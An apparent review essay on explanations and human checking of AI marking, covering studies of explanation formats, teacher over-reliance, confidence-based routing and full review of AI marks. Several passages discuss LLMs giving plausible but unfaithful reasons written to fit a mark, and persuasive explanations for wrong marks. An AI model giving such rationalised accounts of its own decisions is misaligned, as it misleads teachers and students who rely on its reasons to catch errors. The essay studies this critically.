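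Tapwal and colleagues call the systematic production of plausible but unfaithful reasons rationalisation bias. They propose a test that doesn't require access to the inside of the model. A decision passes if

P(decision | texts, label) = P(decision | texts)

or, in words, if an irrelevant label makes no difference to the probability of each decision. The reasons have to pass a similar test, because a label can change the reasons even when the decision stays the same.

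Tapwal and colleagues also tried a way to make an LLM's reasons come from the evidence. The LLM first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations, and can't edit them afterwards. It then scores the texts from the notes alone before saying which text is better. They report that, in tests on document summaries, this made both decisions and reasons markedly less sensitive to labels.

However, an LLM can pass the label test and still give unfaithful reasons. One that always rewarded length but praised clarity would pass, because length is a property of the text, not a label. Fixing the notes in advance also doesn't prevent an LLM from quoting selectively when it writes them.

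Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, measured how closely the wording of LLMs' reasons resembled that of human markers. Such similarity is even weaker evidence of how an LLM reached its mark, because an LLM can write in an examiner's style without marking as an examiner does.

### Are human reasons any better?

One reply is that teachers also decide on a mark first and find reasons for it later. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't report what influenced their judgements. If so, it may be unfair to demand that software give the real reasons for a mark when no human marker can promise to do so.

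Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026) examined this question in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, using 400 grading records from ten human tutors who had marked 100 narrative essays. The records link the passages that tutors cited to criteria such as characters and plot, and to the score. The researchers used a formula to estimate how much of each tutor's judgement the recorded evidence supported. They then removed parts of the record and reapplied the formula.

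Talsania and colleagues found that removing a central criterion (description, depth of theme or characters) lowered the result by about 25% on average, while removing a peripheral one (opening, ending or plot) lowered it by less than 1%. They also report that removing the cited passages had minimal effect, but give no figure. They suggest that tutors' citations may mainly be justifications after the fact.

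The experiment is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. No tutor marked an essay again with the passages removed, so the results show only how the formula responds to incomplete records. The formula does not count how many passages a tutor cited, so part of the difference between criteria and passages comes from its design. The researchers also decided which criteria were central by looking at the effects of removing them, so the larger effect of removing the central ones is unsurprising.

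In a simpler and more informative analysis in the same paper, the number of passages that tutors cited for each criterion explained only 16% of the variation in scores. The count leaves out how good each passage was, so the citations may have mattered more than this suggests. In any case, the records all come from human markers, so they can't show whether software's explanations are faithful.

*The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou, 2026), written with Chris Wheadon, raises the possibility that human markers are black boxes too. Christodoulou and Wheadon run No More Marking, which sells an assessment service based on comparative judgement. Judges pick the better of two pieces of writing, and the company combines many such choices into a scale. Two humans agree on about 85% of choices, and AI judges agree with humans on 82% to 83%. Christodoulou and Wheadon conclude that the AI broadly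 values the same things in children's writing as people do, even though nobody may ever fully understand how it decides.

However, an AI and a human can usually agree even if they judge writing on different grounds. Better writers often write more, so an AI that favoured length would frequently choose the same piece as a human who favoured ideas. They would disagree mainly on unusual cases, such as a short but excellent story. Christodoulou reviews the largest disagreements after every assessment and reports that most are human slips, such as pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. This is a sensible check, but she has a commercial interest in the result, and reviewing disagreements can't find errors that humans and AI share.

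The comparison with human markers is a fair warning against double standards, but it doesn't make an unfaithful explanation any more useful to a teacher. Unlike a tutor, software can re-mark an essay as if for the first time after a researcher deletes one sentence. An unnoticed fault in software also affects every script it marks, rather than just one tutor's pile.

### When it is enough that a teacher can check the reasons

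A teacher can judge whether an essay deserves 59 without knowing how the software reached that mark, because the mark is right if the essay earns it under the rubric. If the stated reason for a lost mark is that the final answer has no unit, the teacher can look for the unit, whether or not its absence actually caused the deduction. *Graph RAG for Automated Short Answer Grading with Feedback* (Xu and Corter, 2026) describes a system that supports this kind of check. It ties scores and feedback to short factual statements that an instructor has approved, so a teacher can trace each claim back to its source.

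Checking a reason helps only if the reason tends to be false when the mark is wrong. In an invented mathematics example, the stated reason is false for 60% of wrong marks and 2% of right ones. A teacher who finds a false reason should multiply the odds that the mark is wrong by 30. In an invented essay example, the reason is "sound analysis that could go further", which a teacher would call false for 10% of wrong marks and 5% of right ones. Finding it false only doubles the odds that the mark is wrong, and finding it true barely lowers them.

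Unfaithful reasons do the most harm to checking when they are true of the script. An LLM that writes its reasons to fit a mark can usually say something true about the script, even if the mark is wrong. A teacher who checks the reason and finds it true may then keep the wrong mark. Experiments with teachers can measure how often this happens.

Checking reasons against scripts one at a time also can't reveal every fault. In the spoon example, the stated reason was true and the mark was right, so only altered copies showed that the software relied on a technical term. A class teacher will rarely have time for such tests, but developers and exam bodies need them to judge whether the software will mark next year's scripts fairly. They can't rely on inspecting the model instead, because even experts find it hard to explain the outputs of current models, according to Ofqual's *Principles of AI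 use in marking*.

Faithful explanations are also useful to students, who want to know how to do better. Suppose a student's feedback is to add more evidence, but the essay got a low mark because it was short. The student could follow the advice by replacing a weak paragraph with a well-chosen quotation and still get the same mark.

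## Which explanation formats help teachers catch errors?

An explanation can accurately describe a student's work and still lead a teacher to keep a wrong mark. How often this happens probably depends on the explanation's format, which might be highlighted words, a short paragraph of reasons or a step-by-step account of how the rubric applies. A format helps a teacher catch errors if it makes her more likely to change wrong marks without making her equally likely to change right ones. Some formats make the software more persuasive, so she accepts more of its marks, both right and wrong. If most of the marks are right, her overall accuracy can rise even though she catches fewer errors.

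### Written reasons and highlighted words

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared explanation formats with 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public. The participants judged tutors' praise rather than marking students' work. They read what a tutor had written to a student who had just solved a mathematics problem, and decided whether the praise was effective. Effective praise names something specific that the student did, so "good job" doesn't qualify. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had decided the correct answers beforehand.

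GPT-4 supplied a label (effective or not), a written reason for the label, and highlighting on the words it classed as meeting the standard. Each participant judged 20 items without AI and 20 in each of four formats. The researchers chose the items so that four of the 20 labels in each format were wrong.

| What participants saw (tutors / public) | Accuracy | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Seconds per item |
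|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70% / 71% | (52% / 54%) | (25% / 22%) | 6.7 / 7.2 |
| Label only | 70% / 74% | 66% / 76% | 21% / 13% | 5.9 / 6.9 |
| Label and written reasons | 73% / 75% | 75% / 80% | 16% / 12% | 10.3 / 11.9 |
| Label and highlights | 71% / 76% | 65% / 79% | 20% / 10% | 11.1 / 12.6 |
| Label, reasons and highlights | 73% / 77% | 72% / 84% | 16% / 8% | 11.9 / 12.1 |

The over-reliance figures are shares of the wrong labels, and the under-reliance figures are shares of the correct labels. The figures in brackets show how often people made the same mistakes on those items without seeing a label.

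Written reasons raised over-reliance by about six percentage points on average across the two groups and lowered under-reliance by about three. Both effects were statistically significant, while highlights had no significant effect on either measure. No explanation significantly changed accuracy. With written reasons, a larger loss on the few wrong labels offset people's small gain on the many right ones.

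The table also shows that written reasons made the tutors reject fewer labels but did not help them tell wrong labels from right ones. With the label alone, they rejected 34% of wrong labels and 21% of right ones, so they were about 1.7 times as likely to reject a wrong label as a right one. With written reasons, they rejected 25% and 16%, a ratio of 1.6. The ratio stayed between 1.6 and 1.8 in all four formats. Since the AI was right 80% of the time, the tutors would have been more accurate if they had accepted every label.

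One cause of these low ratios is that the AI's errors fell on items that people also found hard, and an explanation can't do much for readers who have no reliable judgment of their own to compare it with. Without any AI, the tutors got 52% of those items wrong, about the same as guessing. Seeing the wrong label raised that error rate by 14 percentage points, and reading the AI's reasons raised it by another nine.

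The nine points amount to one extra missed error for roughly every three tutors, since each tutor saw only four wrong labels in each format. Three of those four labels were too harsh and one was too lenient, so the experiment can't show whether reasons make lenient errors harder to catch. The tutors were 22 years old on average and no more accurate than the public when they worked alone. It would be safer to say that they resisted the AI more than other people did, without better judgement to justify it, than to describe them as experts who trusted themselves too much, as Chen and colleagues do.

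A bare label didn't slow people down, but any explanation added at least four seconds per item, more than half the time a tutor had previously spent on one. People given written reasons spent longer and caught fewer errors, so a school that judges checking by how long it takes could easily mistake slower checking for better checking.

### Step-by-step reasons or a summary

In a study closer to a teacher's actual job, Uma and colleagues asked 14 primary mathematics teachers, with 12 years' experience on average, to review marks from the researchers' chain of LLM calls. Each teacher worked through two blocks of 16 questions, with 15 minutes per block. One block had "staged" explanations and the other had summaries.

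For each question, the teacher first read the student's answer and chose whether to mark it herself or use the AI. If she chose the AI, she saw its mark, a High or Low confidence tag and an explanation, and could then accept or change the mark.

In one of the paper's examples, a student has to find the difference between two people's savings. The student gets all three intermediate amounts right but answers 100 without the dollar sign, so the software gives 3 out of 4. The staged explanation goes through each step and its mark, then sets out the rubric the software wrote. In other cases it also quotes the marking guideline the software applied. The summary explains in two sentences that all the values are right but the unit is missing.

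| Explanation | Confidence tag | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio of an override | AI's mark accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | High | 57% | 95% | 12.1 | 84% |
| Staged | Low | 62% | 86% | 4.6 | 48% |
| Summary | High | 64% | 87% | 5.0 | 73% |
| Summary | Low | 69% | 64% | 1.9 | 38% |

The last column shows a share of all questions, including those that teachers marked themselves. The other figures cover only the marks that teachers chose to see.

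Across both confidence tags, the likelihood ratio was 11.5 with staged explanations and 4.6 with summaries, so an override was a much stronger sign of an error when the teacher had seen the steps. However, teachers who saw the steps overrode a smaller share of the wrong marks at both confidence levels. When the tag was High, they kept 43% of the wrong marks, compared with 36% for teachers who saw a summary.

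Which format is better depends on whether a school wants to catch as many of the software's errors as possible or to end up with as few wrong marks as possible. Suppose a teacher reviews 100 marks with a High tag, of which 10 are wrong, and every override of a wrong mark puts it right:

| | Wrong marks kept | Right marks changed | Wrong marks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 0 | 10 |
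| Review with staged explanations | 4.3 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
| Review with summaries | 3.6 | 11.7 | 15.3 |

The teacher catches slightly more errors with summaries, but she also wrongly changes so many correct marks that the students would have been better off without her review. With staged explanations, her review helps a little. This comparison gives all errors equal weight, so the result could change if the software's errors were large and the teacher's were small.

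These calculations rest on very few decisions. Uma and colleagues list a mix of questions, apparently for a single block, with only four wrong marks, two for each confidence tag. With 14 teachers, sensitivity for High-tagged marks comes from at most 28 decisions per format, and the gap between 57% and 64% is about two decisions. The specificity figures for Low-tagged marks come from at most 14 decisions each. Right marks with a High tag were much more common, with up to 154 decisions per format, so the gap between 95% and 87% is the best-supported difference in the table. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that the steps helped teachers accept right marks, but much weaker evidence that they made teachers miss errors.

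Teachers could also choose whether to use the AI, which makes the two formats harder to compare. A teacher who expected to dislike the summaries might have used the AI only for answers she found hard to mark, and then the two formats would have been tested on answers of different difficulty.

Geniebook funded the study and employs two of its authors. It also employed all 14 teachers, who took part as one of their regular duties. Uma and colleagues state that the company had no veto over publication and that the teachers' answers would not affect their jobs. Still, employees may judge their employer's product more favourably than other teachers would, and these teachers already knew the company's marking scheme.

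### Why detailed steps can reassure too much

One teacher in Uma and colleagues' study accepted a mark with a staged explanation because "AI is using the correct rubric and guideline here". But the software can quote the right guideline and still misjudge the answer, or write a bad rubric and follow it perfectly. The researchers attributed 37% of the software's errors to rubrics that didn't fit the question, often because the question had more steps than marks and the software credited the wrong steps. The explanation would still look consistent in such cases. To find the error, a teacher would have to check the software's rubric against the official solution, as well as the student's answer against the rubric.

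She would also have to read the whole explanation carefully. In the savings example, the rubric lists 3750, one person's salary, as the evidence required for two steps, although the second step should lead to 2300. This is probably a slip in preparing the illustration, but a busy teacher could easily miss a similar one in a real rubric.

Summaries had the opposite effect on some teachers. One found it unclear why the software had awarded the marks, so she went back to the student's working. Careful checkers should do this, but in this experiment it led teachers to change many right marks as well as wrong ones, perhaps because they applied the rules less accurately than the software did. The guidelines in the staged explanations helped with this. One teacher had misremembered a recently changed rule about units and corrected herself after reading the guideline.

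On questions worth three or four marks, where there was more to check, teachers who opened the AI's mark and then changed it were also 15 to 20 seconds faster with the steps than with a summary. On questions worth one or two marks, teachers accepted marks faster with a summary. They rated the overall workload as almost the same with both formats.

Uma and colleagues recommend staged explanations for marks with a High tag and summaries, with the steps one click away, for marks with a Low tag. Staged explanations for High-tagged marks would protect correct marks, but their figures give little support for using summaries on Low-tagged ones. In their mix of questions, two out of three Low-tagged marks were wrong. Out of 30 such marks, about nine would still be wrong after a teacher checked them using the steps, compared with about ten using summaries. Fuller explanations for High-tagged marks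 also carry a risk, because the software would then give its most convincing explanations for the errors that teachers have the least reason to suspect.

### How reasons made wrong medical advice more persuasive

The clearest test of how an AI's reasons affect someone who already has the right answer comes from medicine. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 medical students 15 real cases each. For each case, students divided 100 points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from ChatGPT-4o, and then divided the points again. The researchers randomly chose which students saw the AI's reasons, such as a raised white blood cell count or the location of the patient's pain. Students earned more money for putting more points on the right diagnosis.

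The AI was right about 73% of the time. Reasons increased the points on the right diagnosis from 87.4 to 93.7 when the AI was right, but reduced them from 14.3 to 9.4 when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues report these effects as +6.3 and −4.9 points in their main table, but as +4.3 and −4.6 in the abstract and +6.0 and −4.4 in the text. The direction is the same in all three places, but the exact sizes need to be checked before anyone relies on them.

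The average effects conceal large differences between students who started with the right diagnosis and those who didn't:

| Student's first diagnosis | AI's diagnosis | Points on the right diagnosis before advice | After advice alone | After advice with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 86 | 96 | 97 |
| Right | Wrong | 80 | 36 | 21 |
| Wrong | Right | 8 | 75 | 88 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 5 | 4 |

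The students who were right at first and then saw wrong advice resemble a teacher who would have given the fair mark unaided. The advice alone cost them 44 points, and the reasons cost them another 14. Hiding the reasons would therefore have prevented only about a quarter of the damage, because most of it came from seeing a wrong answer at all. Students who were wrong at first gained almost as much from reasons when the AI was right. (In their introduction, Khanna and colleagues attribute the same two effects to students who were *uncertain* at first, which is a different group.)

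To find out whether students trusted the AI too much, the researchers compared their answers with Bayes' rule. If a student's belief in the AI's diagnosis is *p* before the advice, and the AI is right with probability *a* and otherwise equally likely to pick any of the four other diagnoses, then

belief after the advice = *p* × *a* ÷ [*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*) ÷ 4]

If the AI is right 73% of the time, a student who first put 10 points on its diagnosis should raise that to about 55. If she raises it to 80, she is treating the AI as if it were right 90% of the time.

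By this measure, students overestimated the AI even when they saw no reasons. They treated it as 84% accurate when it was right and 76% accurate when it was wrong. With reasons, these figures rose to 88% and 79%. Reasons therefore raised trust by three or four points whether the AI was right or wrong, and hardly helped students tell good advice from bad. Chen and colleagues' tutors showed the same pattern on a different task.

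Reasons still improved the students' average accuracy, by about three points, because the AI was usually right. If the effects in the main table held for other systems, reasons would raise average accuracy for any AI that was right more than about 44% of the time. So a school could find that explanations make its final marks more accurate and wrongly conclude that they help teachers find errors.

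Khanna and colleagues also varied whether the AI gave a single diagnosis or probabilities for several. The equivalent in marking would be "3 out of 4" or "60% chance of 3 marks, 30% chance of 2". When the AI was wrong and gave no reasons, students who saw probabilities put 18 points on the right diagnosis, compared with 10 for students who saw a single answer. When the AI was right, students who saw probabilities put about three fewer points on the right diagnosis. The gain when the AI was wrong is partly automatic, because anyone who copies a list of probabilities leaves some points on the alternatives. But a teacher who sees a 30% chance of 2 marks at least knows which other mark to consider.

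Khanna and colleagues emphasise that giving reasons did more harm when students also saw probabilities than when they saw a single answer (6.6 points against 3.1). Given the margins of error, that difference could easily be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, students who saw both probabilities and reasons still assigned slightly more probability to the right diagnosis than students who saw only a single answer.

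*Fool Me Once?* (2024) helps show why an AI's explanations fail to expose its errors. 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays, with one of three kinds of explanation or none. Explanations improved their performance when the quality of the explanation matched that of the AI's answer. But when the AI's answer was wrong and the explanation was correct, people tended to agree with the AI. Explanations full of mistakes also misled people when the AI's answer was right.

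Vague comments that fit most essays create the same risk in marking. If the format requires the software to state something teachers can check, such as which line of working lost the mark, a wrong mark is more likely to come with a visibly wrong reason.

### What teachers prefer and what improves their feedback

In *Beyond Scores*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven experienced teachers in China about automated assessment. All seven wanted to know how a system had reached its results, and six expected to challenge it when they disagreed. One teacher said they would look for evidence and fall back on professional judgement "unless the explanation is convincing". That is a sensible policy if convincing explanations tend to accompany right answers, but explanations for both right and wrong answers convinced the medical students.

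Teachers' preferences can also differ from their behaviour. In Uma and colleagues' study, teachers rated summaries slightly higher for trust and clarity, yet they accepted more marks when they saw the steps. They also felt less successful with summaries. A school that chose a format by survey might pick summaries, then find that its teachers change more marks.

Students' reactions should also be measured separately. Orgill (2026) tested transparent automated marking of mathematical proofs. Students who saw how the marking worked thought it was more accurate, but were no more willing to let it mark their tests. Neither opinion shows whether the marks were right.

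Written reasons may be more useful for writing feedback than for checking marks. *When AI explains in natural language* (Li, Shan, Raković and colleagues, 2025) compared educators who saw written reasons with others who saw highlighted words or had no AI support. Claire Labs, a software vendor, reports in its summary, *The impact of GenAI explanations on educators’ grading and feedback practices*, that educators with written reasons produced significantly better feedback and were much more satisfied. They also marked more accurately, but the difference was not statistically significant. Educators who had used AI support assessed later work better, even without that support.

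The summary gives no sample size or effect sizes, so the accuracy result could mean that reasons make no difference or that the study was too small to detect a difference. The feedback result is easier to believe, because a teacher who has to write three sentences to a student benefits from a draft, even if the system would have produced an equally fluent draft to justify a wrong mark.

Explanations also help after the marking is over. One teacher in Uma and colleagues' study valued the staged explanations because they would show a parent where a mark came from. Without them, the teacher would have to mark the work again. This helps when the mark is right, but the same record also makes it easier to dismiss a parent's valid complaint about a wrong mark.

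### Formats that could raise doubts about a mark

All the written reasons so far supported the answer beside them. An obvious alternative is to help the teacher look for reasons against it.

Wei and colleagues' platform does part of this job for a task related to marking. It estimates a student's mastery of each topic from the student's answers to test questions, and gives teachers two ways to question an estimate. They can change one of the student's answers from wrong to right, or the reverse, and see whether the estimate changes. They can also enter their own estimate and see what answers the student would have given if that estimate were correct.

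The researchers tested the platform on 21 trainee teachers in three groups. One group had no support, another had statistics such as each question's difficulty, and the third had both the statistics and the explanatory tools. Each trainee estimated students' mastery before and after learning about the platform.

| Group | Fall in average error | p-value for the change |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.013 | 0.55 |
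| Statistics only | 0.033 | 0.45 |
| Statistics and explanatory tools | 0.063 | 0.009 |

The group with all the tools improved significantly, but not significantly more than the group with no support (p = 0.46). The experiment had too few trainees to show whether the tools caused the improvement. All three groups had also tried the full platform before the second test, which may have reduced the differences between them. Wei and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

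The trainees' comments show that the tools can both help and hinder teachers in catching errors. One trainee had put a student's mastery at 30%, but began to doubt their own estimate after seeing on the platform that it would mean the student had answered everything wrong. Another made a check that could help a teacher find a fault in the software. This trainee changed all of a student's answers to right, found that the estimated mastery stayed at 70%, and wanted to know why.

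A similar tool for marking would let a teacher edit a copy of the script and see the new mark. In the earlier answer about the spoons, she could delete the technical term and see that the mark depended on it. But she would need some idea of what to delete, and few teachers would have time to experiment on 30 scripts.

Showing two explanations that can disagree would be less work for a teacher. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people questioned an AI's decision more often when its written and visual explanations conflicted. When both explanations were misleading in the same way, they reinforced each other. The benefit therefore depends on whether the two explanations have a real chance of differing.

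Uma and colleagues' software already marks each answer twice, but when the two markers differ, the teacher sees only the reasons for the selected mark. Showing the reasons for the rejected mark too would give her a specific objection to consider, with little extra work. She would still see no disagreement when both markers made the same mistake, and the researchers found cases of this.

Another option is to ask an LLM for the best case against every mark, but it might always find one, even when the mark was right. Suppose these objections led a teacher to change an extra 20% of wrong marks and an extra 20% of right ones. In a pile of 100 scripts with 10 wrong marks, she would catch two more errors but make 18 more right marks wrong. For the method to help, the objections would have to be noticeably weaker when the mark was right.

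The software could also help without revealing its mark. In Uma and colleagues' experiment, the teacher who had forgotten the rule about units needed the guideline rather than the mark. A screen could show her the relevant guideline and point to the lines of working it applies to. But it is hard to write reasons that don't give the mark away. Anyone who knows the scheme can tell that "The dollar sign is missing" means one mark off. For an essay, a neutral list of the passages relevant to each criterion might work, although the choice of passages could still influence her. She would also have to decide the mark herself, which would lose most of the time the software was supposed to save.

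### How the formats compare

Written reasons have the most consistent evidence against them as a way to catch errors. Tutors, members of the public and medical students all accepted more wrong answers after reading such reasons, although none of them was checking marks. The only experiment here that counted teachers' responses to right and wrong marks separately had 14 participants and used short mathematics answers with written rules. The largest gap in the evidence is on essays, where a plausible reason is easiest to write and hardest to refute. *The X-AIssessment Assistant*, by Keulemans, Meller and colleagues, describes a prototype for explaining AI assessment of university essays. Tools of that kind would be suitable for an experiment that counts responses to right and wrong marks separately. Goulas and colleagues' registered trial of suggested marks with and without a brief explanation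 could also help to fill the gap.

| Format | Benefit | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer or mark alone | Quickest to review, and less persuasive than one with reasons | People still accepted most wrong answers; nothing to show a parent | Moderate: the comparison group in Chen and colleagues' and Khanna and colleagues' experiments, neither on marking |
| Highlighted words | No detectable rise in over-reliance | Nearly doubled tutors' time, with no detectable gain in accuracy | Weak: 95 people, with four wrong labels each |
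| Written reasons | Fewer right answers rejected; probably better feedback to students | More wrong answers accepted | Moderate for over-reliance, though not on marking; weak for feedback, which rests on Claire Labs' summary |
| Step-by-step reasons tied to a rubric | Fewest right marks changed; a record for appeals | Teachers kept about 40% of the wrong marks they saw | Weak: 14 teachers employed by the developer |
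| Short summary of reasons | Slightly more wrong marks caught; teachers liked it | Many more right marks changed | Weak: the same 14 teachers |
| Probabilities for several answers | People kept more faith in a right answer when the AI was wrong | Slightly less help when the AI was right | Weak for marking: one experiment with medical students |
| Tools for changing an answer or testing another estimate | Can expose faults in the software as well as in the teacher's judgement | Takes time, and the teacher needs to know what to test | Very weak: 21 trainees and no significant difference between groups |
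| Reasons against the mark | Give the teacher a specific objection to check | May lead her to change right marks too | A proposal that none of these experiments tested |
| Guidelines and evidence without the mark | Avoid anchoring on the software's number | Most of the work of marking remains | A proposal that none of these experiments tested |

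## Which checking routines catch more errors?

Whatever explanation comes with an automated mark, a school has to decide which scripts a teacher checks and whether she sees the proposed mark before forming her own view. More checking isn't always better, because a teacher can also change a correct mark to a wrong one.

### When checking improves the marks

Suppose a share *p* of the automated marks is wrong, and each override puts a wrong mark right or a right mark wrong. The teacher then corrects *p* × sensitivity of all the marks and spoils (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity) of them. Checking helps only if she corrects more than she spoils, which means that

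sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

The left side is the likelihood ratio of an override, and the right side is the odds that the mark was right.

If 12 of 120 scripts have wrong marks, the likelihood ratio must exceed 108 ÷ 12 = 9. The two teachers below have the sensitivity and specificity that Uma and colleagues found for high-confidence marks. Teacher A sees step-by-step explanations and Teacher B sees summaries.

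| | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Likelihood ratio | 11.4 | 4.9 |
| Wrong marks kept | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| Right marks changed | 5.4 | 14.0 |
| Wrong marks after the review | 10.6 | 18.4 |

Only Teacher A meets the threshold, and checking 120 scripts reduces the number of wrong marks by between one and two. If the software got 5% of marks wrong instead of 10%, the threshold would rise from 9 to 19, and even Teacher A's checking would increase the number of wrong marks, from 6 to about 8.

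The rule counts every error equally, whatever its size. Suppose the errors Teacher B corrects average three marks and those she introduces average one. Her review then removes about 23 marks' worth of error and adds 14, so the students are better off overall, although more of them have a wrong mark. In general, the bar for reducing the total error is (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* multiplied by the average size of an introduced error and divided by that of a corrected one. In this example, it falls from 9 to 3.

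The other assumptions are also generous or uncertain. Many overrides only partly correct a mark, teachers may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, and the right mark for an essay is partly a matter of judgement.

The rule suggests that the same teacher will do better if she checks a pile with a higher proportion of errors. Suppose the software flags 30 of the 120 scripts, including 8 of the 12 with wrong marks. The bar for the flagged pile is only 22 ÷ 8 = 2.75. If Teacher B is as good on these scripts as on the others, about 5.7 of them will have wrong marks when she finishes. Adding the four errors that the software didn't flag gives about 9.7 wrong marks in all, compared with 18.4 when she reviewed everything.

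A teacher may be worse at spotting errors in flagged scripts, because these answers are often hard for people to mark too. In Uma and colleagues' study, teachers who saw summaries had a likelihood ratio of only 1.9 on low-confidence marks, below the threshold.

### How routing by confidence works

Sending only doubtful marks to a teacher requires a confidence score that a school can interpret, and a rule for how much confidence is enough. Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, describe a system for short answers that works as follows:

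1. **Training.** Developers train a small LLM on past answers that humans have marked. It learns to give a probability to every possible mark and proposes the most probable one.
2. **Calibration.** They compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on a separate set of marked answers, and rescale the confidence to fit.
3. **Threshold.** Using the same separate set, they choose the lowest confidence at which the system may mark without a teacher.
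4. **Routing.** The system issues marks at or above the threshold and sends the rest to a teacher.
5. **Learning.** Developers retrain the model on the teacher's corrections, mixed with older examples so that it doesn't forget them, and calibrate it again.

The calibration step divides the model's raw scores, which are logarithms of probabilities, by a single number called the temperature, then turns them back into probabilities. For example, if the model gives one mark a 90% probability and another 10%, a temperature of 2 changes these to 75% and 25% without changing the proposed mark.

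Raikote and colleagues choose the temperature that gives the smallest average gap between confidence and accuracy. To calculate this gap, they group answers into ten bands by confidence, take the difference in each band between the average confidence and the share of marks that were right, then average the differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers. On answers from a data mining course, the chosen temperature reduced the gap from 0.27 to 0.09. The best temperature ranged from 0.34 to 1.82 across three collections of answers, so a school can't reuse the setting from another exam.

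Confidence scores help people choose which marks to check only if the scores are lower for wrong marks than for right ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. If software gives every mark 75% confidence and three-quarters of its marks are right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone find the wrong ones.

Choosing the threshold is partly a decision about which mistakes matter more. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) cites one system whose developers set the threshold to limit automated errors on a trial set of answers, and another whose developers maximised Youden's index. This index is the share of wrong marks sent to a teacher (sensitivity) plus the share of right marks not sent (specificity), minus 1. It gives equal weight to missing an extra 1% of the wrong marks and sending an extra 1% of the right ones for review. An exam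 body would probably accept a good deal of unnecessary review to avoid issuing wrong grades.

### What CHiL(L)Grader achieved

According to the abstract, CHiL(L)Grader marked 35% to 65% of answers automatically with a QWK of at least 0.80, which Raikote and colleagues treat as comparable to human markers. Their detailed results are less impressive, and the table shows the best one for each collection.

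| Answers | Marked automatically | QWK of automatic marks | QWK of marks sent for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| University data mining | 35.1% | 0.882 | 0.535 |
| Engineering courses | 44.6% | 0.840 | 0.420 |
| Elementary school science | 36.1% | 0.764 | 0.253 |

Marking of the science answers never reached a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.80, and the largest share of answers marked at that level was about 45%, not 65%. On the engineering answers, a lower threshold let the system mark 90% automatically, but the QWK fell to 0.672. The routing did work, in that the marks it held back agreed much less with the reference marks than the ones it issued.

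The data mining result comes from a batch of 131 answers, and the system marked only about 46 of them by itself. Raikote and colleagues credit much of the high QWK to learning from teachers' corrections. But the system had accepted 97.7% of the previous batch of 130, which left about three answers for a teacher to correct. Three corrections seem unlikely to have made most of the difference, even with older examples mixed in.

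No teachers took part, either. The researchers used the reference marks as the corrections, which assumes a teacher who catches every error and never changes a correct mark. The experiment therefore shows which marks would reach a teacher, but not what she would do with them. She would also still have to review 55% to 65% of the answers in the table.

### Errors made with high confidence

Routing can't catch a wrong mark that the software gives with high confidence, and such marks are common. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, had seven open-weight LLMs judge whether answers in chemistry, electronics and elementary science met particular rubric items. They measured each LLM's confidence in three ways: its own rating from 1 to 10, the probability it gave to its "yes" or "no", and how often it gave the same verdict across five runs.

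About three-quarters of the LLMs' judgements were correct, but 86% of the confidence scores from the first two methods were above 0.8. A school that used 0.8 as its threshold with either method would therefore send few judgements to a teacher. Self-rated confidence was the best calibrated of the three methods. With it, the larger models could have handled 31% of the elementary science judgements while keeping errors among them to 10%, but only 4% of the judgements on long chemistry answers.

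Repeating the marking was no better, although it cost five times as much to run. All five verdicts agreed in 89.5% of cases, leaving only 10.5% with any disagreement. About a quarter of the majority verdicts were wrong, so more than half of those wrong verdicts must have been unanimous.

Those models are weaker than the best now available, but stronger ones also make confident errors. In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments* (Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 marked 520 handwritten exam submissions, most from India's selection process for the International Physics Olympiad. Of the 1,724 question parts that it marked with high confidence and didn't flag for review, 87 (5%) differed from the official mark by more than one point, compared with 7% of all 7,058 parts in the study. The two figures may cover different mixes of questions, but the model's confidence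 doesn't seem to have distinguished good marks from bad ones very well.

A teacher who reviewed the marks the AI was confident about might catch these errors, though people tend to check less when an AI is confident, as the fact-checking experiment found. A school that uses routing therefore needs another way to find errors in the marks that nobody reviews.

### Reviewing every mark in a Michigan economics course

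Two university teams have tried full review in real courses. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, tested FeedbackWriter in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. For each rubric item, the tool uses GPT-4o to highlight the relevant sentences in an essay, judge whether the student has met the item, and draft a comment. The boxes for comments and scores start empty, so students receive only what a teaching assistant adds.

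The researchers randomly chose which assistants would use the tool for the first of two essays, and the groups swapped for the second. For each essay, the assistants without the tool used the same screen with no AI suggestions.

Assistants reversed 11.3% of the AI's judgements and kept the rest. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* presents these reversals as a sign of how important human oversight is. They show that the assistants were willing to overrule the AI, but not how many of its errors the assistants missed.

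A separate check in the same paper helps estimate how many errors the assistants missed. An expert judged 2,100 rubric items in 60 of the essays, and GPT-4o, following the same procedure as the tool, agreed with the expert on 84.6% of them. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did only slightly better, at about 86%. If the AI was wrong about 15.4% of all items and the assistants reversed only 11.3%, they left at least a quarter of the errors uncorrected, even if every reversal was right. This estimate is rough because the 60 essays may not be typical and the expert may sometimes have been wrong.

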